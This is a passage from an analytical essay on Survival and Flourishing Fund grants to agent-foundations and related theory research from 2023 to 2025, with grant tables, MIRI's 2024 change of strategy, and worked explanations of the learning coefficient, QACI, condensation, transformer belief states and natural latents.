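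Lightspeed made its grants in two instalments. SFF's main table omits the first and adds the second to the amounts SFF's own evaluators recommended. It also omits many recipients whose receiving charity had not been settled. Lightcone did not publish a separate list, so the fuller figures are in the round's announcement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Orthogonal is the most extreme case. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it, the most for any recipient in the programme, with $438,000 in the first instalment. A $275,000 Speculation Grant from SFF replaced the second instalment, so Orthogonal was due $713,000 in total, about thirteen times the figure in the main table. Lightspeed also recommended $266,000 for James Payor, another core recipient, who has no row in the table for that round.

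The table below compares the two records for the core and adjacent groups. The last column includes Lightspeed's money, Speculation Grants where they replaced a smaller amount, and the PIBBSS grant from the first half of the year.

| Recipient | 2022 | 2023, main table | 2023, announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $0 | $55,000 | $713,000 |
| James Payor | $0 | $0 | $266,000 |
| Timaeus | $0 | $455,000 | $455,400 |
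| PIBBSS | $0 | $186,000 | $646,000 |
| ACS | $425,000 | $58,000 | $243,500 |
| Topos Institute | $1,050,000 | $73,000 | $139,000 |
| Total | $1,475,000 | $827,000 | $2,462,900 |

Funding for these groups fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023 according to the main table, but rose by two-thirds according to the announcements. Core grants alone total $979,000 in the announcements and $55,000 in the main table. This difference also affects any multi-year total based on the main table.

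Some other Lightspeed grants probably belong in the same category, including $100,400 for "Jha Agent Foundations Research", $32,500 for "Fox Agency Research" and $9,000 for an "Agency Foundations Hackathon". The list doesn't describe these projects further, so classifying them by name is risky, particularly for grants such as the $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory". ALTER was due $339,900, although the main table lists only $23,000.

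A different group of evaluators chose the Lightspeed grants, so not all of this money is evidence that SFF's evaluators supported theory. SFF's own panel recommended $9.16 million in that half-year, none of it for core recipients. Among the adjacent groups, it recommended $426,000 for Timaeus, $186,000 for PIBBSS, $12,000 for ACS and $4,000 for Topos. Over all of 2023, SFF's panels recommended $1,157,000 for all these groups, or just under 4% of the money, compared with 8% in 2022.

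SFF's panel may have given Orthogonal nothing because Lightspeed was already giving it $493,000. Lightspeed finished first, and the panel took its amounts into account to avoid giving applicants too much. Evaluators might reasonably have thought $493,000 was enough for a new group, even if they liked its work. The $4,000 for Topos is harder to explain this way, because Lightspeed had given Topos nothing. The previous year, a different panel had thought Topos should get $653,000.

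So in 2023 Tallinn's money did reach agent foundations, but mostly by a route that SFF's panel did not control. This is better evidence for a claim about Tallinn as a donor, or about Lightcone as a judge of alignment research, than for the usual claim about SFF. Grants can also depend heavily on who evaluates the applications. Two panels with the same main donor and largely the same applicants gave about 8% and 0% of their money to core recipients.

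### Timaeus and the learning coefficient

Timaeus, the theory group that SFF's panel favoured most in late 2023, studies trained networks, mainly using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden signed the group's announcement, which is listed in LessWrong's *Organization Updates*.

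Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its loss is low. (Loss is a measure of error.) Many different settings of the weights usually give almost the same loss. The learning coefficient, written λ, describes how much room there is around a particular solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller,

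V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so a learner can specify the weights quite loosely and still do well. In an ordinary statistical model, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far lower. This makes λ a better measure of a solution's complexity than a count of the weights.

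Two tiny models show the difference. Each has two weights, and in each case the right output is always zero.

- Model A takes two unrelated inputs, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results. With suitably scaled inputs, its loss is w₁² + w₂². To do well, both weights must be close to zero, so the good settings form a disc with area πε, and λ is 1.
- Model B takes one input and multiplies it by w₁ and then by w₂, as a network with two layers would. Its loss is (w₁w₂)². If either weight is zero, the other can be anything, so the good settings form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)), and λ is ½.

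| Permitted loss, ε | Area of good settings, A | Area of good settings, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter shrinks A's area by a factor of 100 but B's by a factor of only about seven. B has as many weights as A, but the data constrain them much less. The point where the arms of the cross meet is called a "singularity", which gives the theory its name.

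Watanabe's central result relates λ to learning. For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates on the data, the preferred region of weights after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 10,000 examples, the complicated solution's accuracy advantage is 100, but the penalty for its extra complexity is about 368, so the learner selects the simple one. After 100,000 examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 461, so the learner selects the complicated one. The switch happens at around 42,600 examples. The learner can therefore change solutions quite abruptly even though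 the data arrive steadily.

Timaeus looks for similar changes in real networks as they train. Researchers call this approach developmental interpretability, by analogy with the study of how embryos develop. If new internal structure forms in distinct stages, a change in λ might reveal a stage that is hard to see in the loss alone. Tallinn also funded other work in this area. SFF recommended $20,000 for the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, and Lightspeed recommended $50,900 for a separate project on developmental interpretability.

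Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights and make many small random changes, with a force that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They then measure how much the loss rises on average and multiply the rise by n/log n. If n is one million and the average rise is 0.0005, the estimate is about 36. A network with more freedom around its solution would have a smaller rise and a lower estimate. Repeating this at checkpoints saved during training gives a curve of λ over time.

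The theory may not carry over to networks trained in practice. Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill and may never reach the region the formula predicts. The estimates also depend on choices such as the strength of the restoring force. Even a reliable estimate would be only one number. It might show that a network had reorganised itself at a certain point in training, but a researcher would have to look inside the network to find out whether it had learned a rule of grammar or a way to deceive its users.

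Timaeus can investigate these problems by training networks and checking the results, which probably made it easier for evaluators to support. Its mathematics is as abstract as much of agent foundations, but it describes networks that already exist. A panel that generally preferred experiments could therefore still fund Timaeus.

### Orthogonal and QACI

Orthogonal had no such connection to existing systems. Leake announced it in 2023, in *Orthogonal*, as an agent foundations organisation that largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk. She thought other organisations might gain time by restraining their AI systems, and Orthogonal would use that time to do the necessary research. She did not expect Orthogonal itself to slow AI down.

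Its approach, formal-goal alignment, is to write down a goal, entirely in mathematics, that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and chooses actions accordingly. The goal has to be fully mathematical because an AI's concepts may change as it learns. John Wentworth studies when the concepts of people and AI systems will match, but Leake wanted a goal that would not depend on a match.

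Of course, nobody knows how to write human values as an equation. Orthogonal's best candidate for a goal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), tries to avoid the problem by using mathematics to point at a person who could work out what to value. Roughly, the construction has these steps:

1. A person receives a computer file containing a question, q, and spends a fixed period writing an answer, r. The AI gets copies of both files.
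2. The goal defines a large set of computer programs, each simulating a possible universe. Simpler programs count for more.
3. In each simulated universe, the mathematics locates the data that make up q and r.
4. It replaces q with another question, q′, lets the simulation continue from there, and reads off whatever the person writes in place of r.
5. The result is the answer that the person would have given to q′. The AI acts on these answers, weighted across the possible universes.

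The new question might be which action the AI should take, or what it should try to maximise. The simulated person could also pass notes to another simulated period by asking a further question. A long chain of these periods would allow years of thought, although only one ever took place in reality. No computer could run all these simulations, so the AI would have to make its best guess at the answer, as a person can estimate a sum they can't complete.

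Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, suggests that the simulated person could also take over some difficult parts of agent foundations. These include the choice of a decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions) and embedded agency (how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of). If this worked, Orthogonal would not have to solve these problems in advance, but it would have to be confident that the person could.

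The most serious technical objection concerns step 3. The question has to be located in the physical world, where files have no labels and the same data may exist in several places. Leake called this problem "blob location", a blob being a string of data. Suppose the shortest description of where to find the question in the person's working folder takes 300 bits, but one for a copy on a backup server takes only 290. If each extra bit halves a description's weight, the backup counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. The mathematics would then change the question in the backup, which the person never reads. The person would write r as before, and the AI would treat r as the answer to every question it asked.

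An obvious repair for that case is to require that a change in the question affect the answer. But this requirement must also be expressed mathematically, and a simulated file could influence an answer in strange ways that have nothing to do with a person reading it. Errors also matter more here than in most software, because the aim is to build an AI that pursues the formula exactly, including any mistake in it.

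Readers of Leake's posts raised the more familiar objection that no formula could capture morality. QACI partly avoids this problem by leaving moral judgments to the simulated person. But the proposal then depends on how well that person would judge while cut off from everyone else and aware that an AI may act on the answer.

Critics also asked how Orthogonal could finish before someone else built a dangerous AI, since AI companies train their systems on data and none of these systems takes a mathematical goal as its input. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* replies that, once the group had a design, it might ask the large AI organisations to merge and help build it, and that existing AI could be useful along the way. It adds that trying to align current systems was a mistake from the start, because an AI powerful enough to save the world would have killed everyone before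 anybody aligned it. Even if that is right, the plan depends on the companies giving up their products for an untested design.

Nobody could test QACI as a whole on an existing system. Lightspeed's evaluators and at least one of SFF's Speculators were still willing to support it in 2023, but SFF lists no later grant to Orthogonal.

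## 2024: MIRI winds down its theory work and its researchers seek other support

While Orthogonal was getting started, MIRI was giving up agent foundations, the field it had done the most to create. It parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024 because the two men who had set the team up no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. SFF held its next round in the second half of that year, when several experienced theorists had just lost their employer. Its evaluators recommended $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat, one of MIRI's mathematicians, and no other core recipient got anything in that round.

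### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI has changed strategy several times. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He concluded that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that agent foundations became its focus in 2013 and that a different, engineering-heavy research programme took priority from 2017 to 2020.

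In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Agent foundations work continued on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while MIRI looked for a better plan.

In 2023 MIRI decided to try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon gives two reasons. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers gave dates for artificial general intelligence, and the median was nine years away. The second is that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very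 unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

One colleague dissented in a footnote, accepting a short-term push on policy but considering research MIRI's greater advantage over the longer run. The colleague suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI still promised to expand the research team. In April, it told newsletter readers that it still supported various technical research programmes, although communication and policy now came first. In June, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon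 enough.

The announcement praised the team's research, so the decision had more to do with how little time MIRI thought was left before advanced AI than with the quality of the work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion later called the team "a slam dunk at the time". A donor who expected advanced AI to take thirty years could therefore agree with most of what MIRI said about the research and still want to fund it.

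Some readers thought that MIRI's own strategy gave it a reason to keep paying. One of them argued under the announcement that a halt is useful because it buys time to solve alignment, so MIRI shouldn't abandon people working on the problem. Someone from MIRI replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations specifically, but that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. The same person thought it good that the field existed, but didn't explain who else would keep it going until a halt came.

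### What happened to the researchers

MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, as it had done for AI Impacts. It rejected both options. The second would have let the researchers receive SFF grants through a charity.

One reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but came to support it after talking to the team. The reader now thought that researchers with their own institution could raise money and set their own agendas, instead of working for an organisation that had no hope for their work. The reader was also helping the researchers look for a charity to receive grants. After a few weeks, the effort looked likely to work for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

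In August, Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had secured no funding. He had lost much of his research time that year to the discussions that led to the team's end, and then to grant applications and job hunting. He set up a page where readers could support him monthly, though he did not expect it to become his main income.

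He planned to continue the same research, on what he calls tiling agents. He studies when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as the ones that make it safe. An agent can check a copy by comparing it with the original, but it can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski looks for conditions under which such trust is justified.

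Demski also regretted MIRI's secrecy. Years of highly secretive work had left him feeling burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly. The secrecy probably also made the researchers harder to fund once they left, because grant evaluators with little time rely heavily on what is already public. Demski planned to publish more and to hold some of his research calls in public.

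Neither Demski nor Garrabrant has a separate entry in SFF's 2024 list. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere. Eisenstat has an entry, and MIRI is one of the two charities listed as receiving his grant. So MIRI, which had declined to house the team as a group, was still willing to handle money for one of its former members.

### MIRI's own grants and reserves

SFF had stopped supporting MIRI long before the team left. SFF's table of past recommendations lists $340,000 for MIRI in the first half of 2020, $543,000 in the second half, nothing from 2021 to 2023, and $54,000 in 2024. A search by receiving charity also shows $1,190,000 from 2021 to 2023, but MIRI received that money on behalf of AI Impacts.

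MIRI's finances seem to explain the gap better than a loss of faith in agent foundations among SFF's evaluators. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and, thanks to major support in 2020 and 2021 and a smaller research programme, had not needed to raise more money "in some time". It therefore had little reason to apply to SFF in those years, and whether it did remains unknown, since the update doesn't mention applying.

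MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, which implies spending of at least $16.4 million from 2022 to 2024. Depending on its investment returns and on how much donors gave without being asked, it may well have started 2022 with about $30 million. Given reserves of that size, an evaluator could reasonably have valued another dollar to MIRI at close to zero, even while admiring its research.

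SFF's $54,000 grant in 2024 would have covered less than four days of MIRI's spending. By the time the evaluators recommended it, MIRI's theorists had left and it was building up teams for communications and technical governance. MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would want to fund this new work. A small general grant in the year of that change is poor evidence of whether SFF favored theory work.

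### SFF's theory grants in 2024

The 2024 round distributed $19.86 million. These are its theory-related grants and the part of each already awarded as a Speculation Grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Recipient | Total | Speculation Grant | Place in the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Directions | $103,000 | $20,000 | Core |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $40,000 | Adjacent |
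| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $120,000 | Adjacent |
| ACS | $64,000 | $40,000 | Adjacent |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $260,000 | Outside |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | $50,000 | Outside |
| Simplex | $74,000 | $45,000 | Outside |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $40,000 | Separate |

Core grants made up about 0.5% of the money. Core grants and grants to adjacent groups totaled $723,000, or 3.6%, close to the share SFF's own panels gave in 2023. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm together received $2,767,000, nearly four times as much.

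Including the three outside groups in the table raises the total to $1,254,000, or 6.3%. The largest of their grants, to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, hardly reflects the evaluators' judgment, because they recommended only $53,000 and the Institute kept its much larger Speculation Grant. The Alignment Research Center's grant is easier to interpret than its large 2022 grant. Its Evals Team had since become a separate organisation, METR, which received its own grant in this round, so money for the Center was now much more likely to reach its theorists.

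SFF also calculated what its evaluators would have done with more money. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists a further $70,000 for Eisenstat if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $130,000 if it had been $10 million larger. He would have received 1.4% of the first extra $5 million, compared with 0.5% of the actual round. At least one evaluator evidently thought he could use more money well, and his grant was smaller partly because the budget was limited.

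### Eisenstat and condensation

Eisenstat's best-known recent work is condensation, a mathematical theory of how to divide a description of the world into concepts. His paper on it came out in 2025, so the 2024 panel's decision rested mostly on confidence in him as a mathematician. Like Wentworth's work, the theory addresses when two minds will share a concept, but it approaches the problem through the organisation of information.

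Standard information theory studies how to store data in as little space as possible, but a perfectly compressed file is usually useless until somebody unpacks all of it. Condensation favors storing data so that a person can answer particular questions by fetching only a little of it. It splits the information into parts, labels each part with the questions it helps answer, and counts how much a person has to fetch for any combination of questions.

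Suppose an office answers questions about rainfall in two villages and about a bus timetable. Each village's rainfall depends on the regional weather, which takes 3 bits to describe, and on local conditions, which take 2 bits per village. The timetable takes 4 bits and is unrelated to the rainfall. The office could keep one file for everything, one file per question, or four files: regional weather, local conditions in each village, and the timetable.

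| Questions asked | Least possible | One file | File per question | Four files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One village | 5 bits | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Both villages | 7 bits | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Timetable | 4 bits | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 11 bits | 11 | 14 | 11 |

Only the last arrangement requires as little reading as possible for every combination of questions, which makes it a "perfect" condensation. It has a file for the regional weather, which nobody asks about, because two questions both need that information. A shared file like this is roughly what the theory means by a concept.

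The main result, the objectivity theorem, implies that if two people both organise the same data nearly perfectly, their parts will correspond. *Elementary Condensation*, an introduction to the paper, summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a set of data contains. If that held for a person and an AI system observing the same world, the person could hope to find human concepts inside the system.

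Real data won't allow perfect arrangements, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how much imperfection it allows. *Research directions in condensation*, which appears to be Eisenstat's own survey of open problems, defines an "almost perfect" condensation by three conditions. The number of hidden parts must be limited. It must be possible to work out each hidden part from enough of the observations it influences. And the hidden parts must come close to satisfying a Markov condition, which restricts how the narrower parts can depend on each other once the broader ones are known.

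In the survey's example, each die has an unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of two dice. With enough observations, an almost perfect condensation has one hidden part for each die's bias, plus a part for whatever is peculiar to each observation. Two people who condense the data well should therefore both identify the individual dice, even though neither has seen a die rolled alone. This fails if two dice nearly always appear in the same sums, because nobody could then tell which of them had which bias. Under the theory, a one-to-one match between two people's concepts requires the concepts to influence clearly different sets of observations.

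The theory can treat two things separately when one is far larger than the other, but it has trouble at intermediate sizes, where many ordinary concepts fall. For example, a photograph of a tree contains information about the tree's position and the shape of a branch, and anyone who ignores the area around the branch will know less about the tree.

A random walk, in which a marker moves one step up or down at each moment, illustrates what might survive in such cases. Suppose Alice summarises a walk of 1,000 steps by its height at step 500, while Bob records its height at steps 333 and 667. Bob hasn't recorded the height Alice uses, but he can estimate it with a typical error of about 9, compared with 22 if he knew only where the walk began. If he also records the heights at steps 480 and 520, his error falls to about 3. In the survey, Eisenstat expects a similar relationship between people's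 concepts, with a few of one person's determining each of the other's. The concepts wouldn't match one to one, but translation might still be possible.

The survey calls for examples that are "a bit less artificial" than the dice, and says that the conditions for almost perfect condensation have no clear connection with the scores that motivated the theory. It is not known whether anything like an almost perfect condensation exists for the data used to train a language model, and the theory's usefulness for AI depends on the answer.

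The work is also some way from its intended use. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes how researchers in this area, including Wentworth and Lorell, hope to identify the concepts that structure an AI system's understanding, then use them to inspect how safe the system is, or to find the part that works like a goal and replace it with what the user wants. It estimates that one to ten people work on this full-time. With so few people, a grant of $103,000 is a noticeable share of the field's income, even though it was a tiny part of SFF's round.

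### Simplex and belief states

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex, whose work starts from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. If two histories lead to the same odds for everything that could happen next, the observer can treat them as one.

Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it prints a letter, which matches its state 80% of the time and is each of the other two letters 10% of the time. It then stays in the same state with probability 90% or moves to each of the others with probability 5%. An observer who knows how the machine works but can't see its state starts by assigning each state a probability of one third.

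If the machine prints "a", the observer's belief becomes 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. Allowing for a possible change of state makes it 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%. If the next letter is "b", the belief becomes about 38% A, 56% B and 7% C. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Plotting the points for every possible history can produce a fractal pattern that depends entirely on the machine.

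In work published in 2024, Shai, Riechers and their colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the output of a three-state machine of this sort. They never showed the network the hidden states. They then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input, and found a single linear formula that converted them into the ideal observer's three probabilities. The converted activations reproduced the fractal.

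Another machine prints two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the two were equal and 1 if they differed, and repeats. The first bit of a group doesn't change the odds for the second, but it determines how the third will depend on the second. If the first was 0, the third will match the second, and if the first was 1, the third will be its opposite. A transformer can look back over the whole sequence at each step, so the network could have worked without tracking this difference until it had to predict the third bit. The researchers found that it already represented such histories differently after the first bit, with the information spread over several of its layers.

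This suggests that training a network to predict only the next symbol can give it something like a set of beliefs about the process behind the symbols. If the same is true of large models, researchers might one day be able to identify a model's beliefs, including those about the people testing it. But the experimenters knew the right answer in advance because they had built the machine, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human language. A linear formula can also recover information that a network contains but doesn't use, so a good fit alone does not show that the beliefs affect what the network does.

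Simplex works with trained networks and can test its predictions as Timaeus can, but it received only $74,000, so being able to run experiments evidently wasn't enough to attract a large grant.

### Topos and models that fit together

The Topos Institute's work is harder to connect with AI risk. The institute applies category theory to scientific models so that people can build parts of a model separately and know what will happen when they combine them.

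For example, in one model every 100 extra patients might lead to 40 staff absences, while in another every 100 absences might lead to 200 extra patients because treatment comes late. Neither model contains a feedback loop, but connecting them creates one. Each round multiplies the number of extra patients by 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so an initial 100 eventually becomes 500 in total. If 100 patients caused 60 absences instead, the factor would be 1.2 and the number would keep growing. A compositional theory gives rules for calculating the behaviour of the whole from that of its parts. It also guarantees that connecting two diagrams and then turning the result into equations gives the same answer as turning each diagram into equations and then connecting those.

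CatColab, the institute's software, lets people draw such models in a browser and work on them together. The safety argument is that people could model part of the world explicitly, specify outcomes to avoid, and check an AI system's proposed plan against the model before anyone carries it out. They could do this without understanding the system's reasoning, but the model would have to be accurate enough to include whatever might go wrong. A capable system searching for plans that pass the check might find one that fails in a way the model leaves out. Better tools for combining models help people build large models more than they help with this problem.

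SFF's evaluators gave Topos $213,000 in 2024, compared with $1,050,000 in 2022 and $73,000 in 2023. With a budget $5 million larger, they would have given Topos nothing more, or too little for SFF to list. With a budget $10 million larger, they would have added $70,000. The Initiative Committee nevertheless gave Topos $400,000 that year, so most of its 2024 money from SFF's two channels came from the one in which the evaluators had no say. The Committee's listed grants for 2024 total $16.61 million, and none of that went to a core recipient.

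### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In mid-2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, decided to stop funding several smaller areas, but it did not publish a full list. Oliver Habryka said publicly that the decision affected organisations associated with the rationality community, including his own Lightcone Infrastructure. Much of agent foundations comes from this community, which is centred on LessWrong. Moskovitz, discussing the decision online, cited the limits of his own time and attention as well as risks to reputation.

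The decision concerned areas and associations, and did not appear to target agent foundations. MIRI was already winding down its team for its own reasons. Any harm to theorists was more likely indirect, through the forum where they publish and the charity that receives grants for some of them.

Tallinn's money made a large difference to Lightcone. SFF's evaluators recommended $513,500 for it in 2024, and the Initiative Committee gave it another $1,720,000 in general support. That is about three times what the evaluators gave to all the core and adjacent theory groups that year. Some of the money kept LessWrong running, which theorists use as their main journal and meeting place. But Lightcone does many other things, so counting theory grants can't show how much of the benefit went to theorists.

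## 2025: grants to individual theorists and small agent-foundations groups

SFF's evaluators recommended $1,667,000 for core recipients in 2025, about sixteen times the $103,000 they recommended in 2024. Of the six recipients, only Eisenstat had also received a grant in 2024. The amounts below come from SFF.

| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation Grant awarded earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 |
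| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| AFFINE, Technical Research | $165,000 | $20,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| AFFINE, Algorithm Design | $79,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,667,000 | $630,000 |

The core recipients' total is just under 5% of the round's $34.33 million, and less than the $2,035,000 for a single forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The four adjacent groups were awarded more, $2,216,000, but $1,526,000 of that was in Matching Pledges, which no core recipient had. The core recipients got more than twice as much unconditional money as the adjacent groups, after getting less in each of the previous three years.

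### Where the increase came from

The size of the 2025 round explains little of the increase in core recipients' funding, although the round was much larger than the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected to distribute. If core recipients had kept their 2024 share of about 0.5%, they would have received roughly $178,000. Even with another $10 million, the 2024 panel would have raised Eisenstat's grant to only $233,000, a seventh of what core recipients got in 2025.

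Most of the increase went to recipients who were not on the 2024 list. Eisenstat's grant grew by $490,000, and the other five recipients account for the remaining $1,074,000. SFF gave no reason for the rise in its announcement. The five may have applied to SFF for the first time, or they may have applied unsuccessfully in 2024. At least three of them had other sources of money. Lightspeed Grants had recommended money for Payor in 2023, and Wentworth and Lorell thank the Long-Term Future Fund as well as SFF in *Natural Latents* (2025).

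Speculators had awarded Wentworth, Lorell and Payor a total of $540,000 before the panel made its decisions, and the final recommendations for the three totaled $690,000. Across the whole round, Speculation Grants covered only about a fifth of the recommended money. Unlike those three, Eisenstat received all but $20,000 of his $593,000 from the panel. Its named members included Soares and Bourgon, two leaders of his former employer, MIRI.

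### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's paper generalizes the argument about Alice, Bob and the bent coin. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. In the general form, the two runs of flips are replaced by any two things, X₁ and X₂, that both agents observe. The paper calls a latent "natural" if it has two properties. Bob's B has the first, mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Alice's A has the second, redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent.

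Suppose two newspapers each print the result of last night's football match and one local story of their own. The result is a natural latent. A reader can get it from either paper, and once they know it, the first paper doesn't help them guess what else is in the second. Bob might have a stranger concept, such as "the result together with the first paper's local story". This concept also accounts for everything the papers share, and it contains the result.

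The main theorem applies when Alice knows almost nothing about how Bob's model works. Suppose they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The argument about the coin proves the "if" half. For the "only if" half, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

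A natural latent is the smallest quantity that satisfies mediation, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that very different minds may converge on natural latents for these reasons. A system that can pass along only limited information would tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that has to cope with losing any one input would tend to track what several inputs agree on.

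For approximate cases, the paper measures the errors in bits. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ and redundancy by at most ε₂, someone who knows the mediator has at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty left about the redundant latent.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which face came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common face is nearly redundant, because the two batches will agree unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which face was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

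A rough check gives an error of the same size. A thousand flips estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which is 6% of the range. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so four times as many flips would halve it.

The more common face is a crude concept, though. Knowing that heads came up more often still leaves a lot to learn about how many heads to expect next time, so it does not satisfy mediation. The bias comes much closer to being natural, but no finite number of flips is enough to determine it exactly. Alice could round it, which makes it easier to work out from one batch, but the two batches still share some information about the digits she dropped. With longer batches she can round less.

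Sometimes no useful natural latent exists. Suppose two newspapers each print only a forecast, rain or dry, with the two equally common, and the papers agree on nine days in ten. Because every combination of forecasts sometimes occurs, any quantity that a reader can work out with certainty from either paper alone must always have the same value, and a constant can't explain why the papers usually agree. If Alice uses the first paper's forecast as her concept and Bob uses the second's, Bob has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, out of a possible 1.

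In the exact case, a natural latent exists only when two observations agree perfectly on something and are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell think parts of the physical world come close to this. Their standard example is a gas in a sealed container, where any moderately large chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature and chunks far enough apart have almost nothing else in common. The error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so the way an agent groups its observations also matters. A thousand rolls of a loaded die give a poor bound when treated as a thousand observations and a much better one when treated as two batches of 500.

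The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a bigger problem for alignment. People want this kind of guarantee mainly for systems that understand the world better than they do, and such a system will predict many things differently. The theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so a person and an AI system could disagree about everything else. But they must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the system must not have an explanation of either that changes its predictions. The theorem would not apply to an AI system that could predict the individual flips from the movement of Carol's thumb, even if the system also knew the coin's bias.

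The paper includes no experiment on a trained network, but it cites existing evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have had some success merging separately trained networks. This is decent evidence that minds share concepts, but much weaker evidence that the shared concepts are natural latents, since networks trained on human writing could pick up human concepts even if those concepts meet neither condition. The paper describes itself as only a first step, valuable for providing "any mathematical foothold at all".

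Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses the same question, so SFF's evaluators put $1,081,000, about two-thirds of the core money, into a single problem.

### CORAL and infra-Bayesianism

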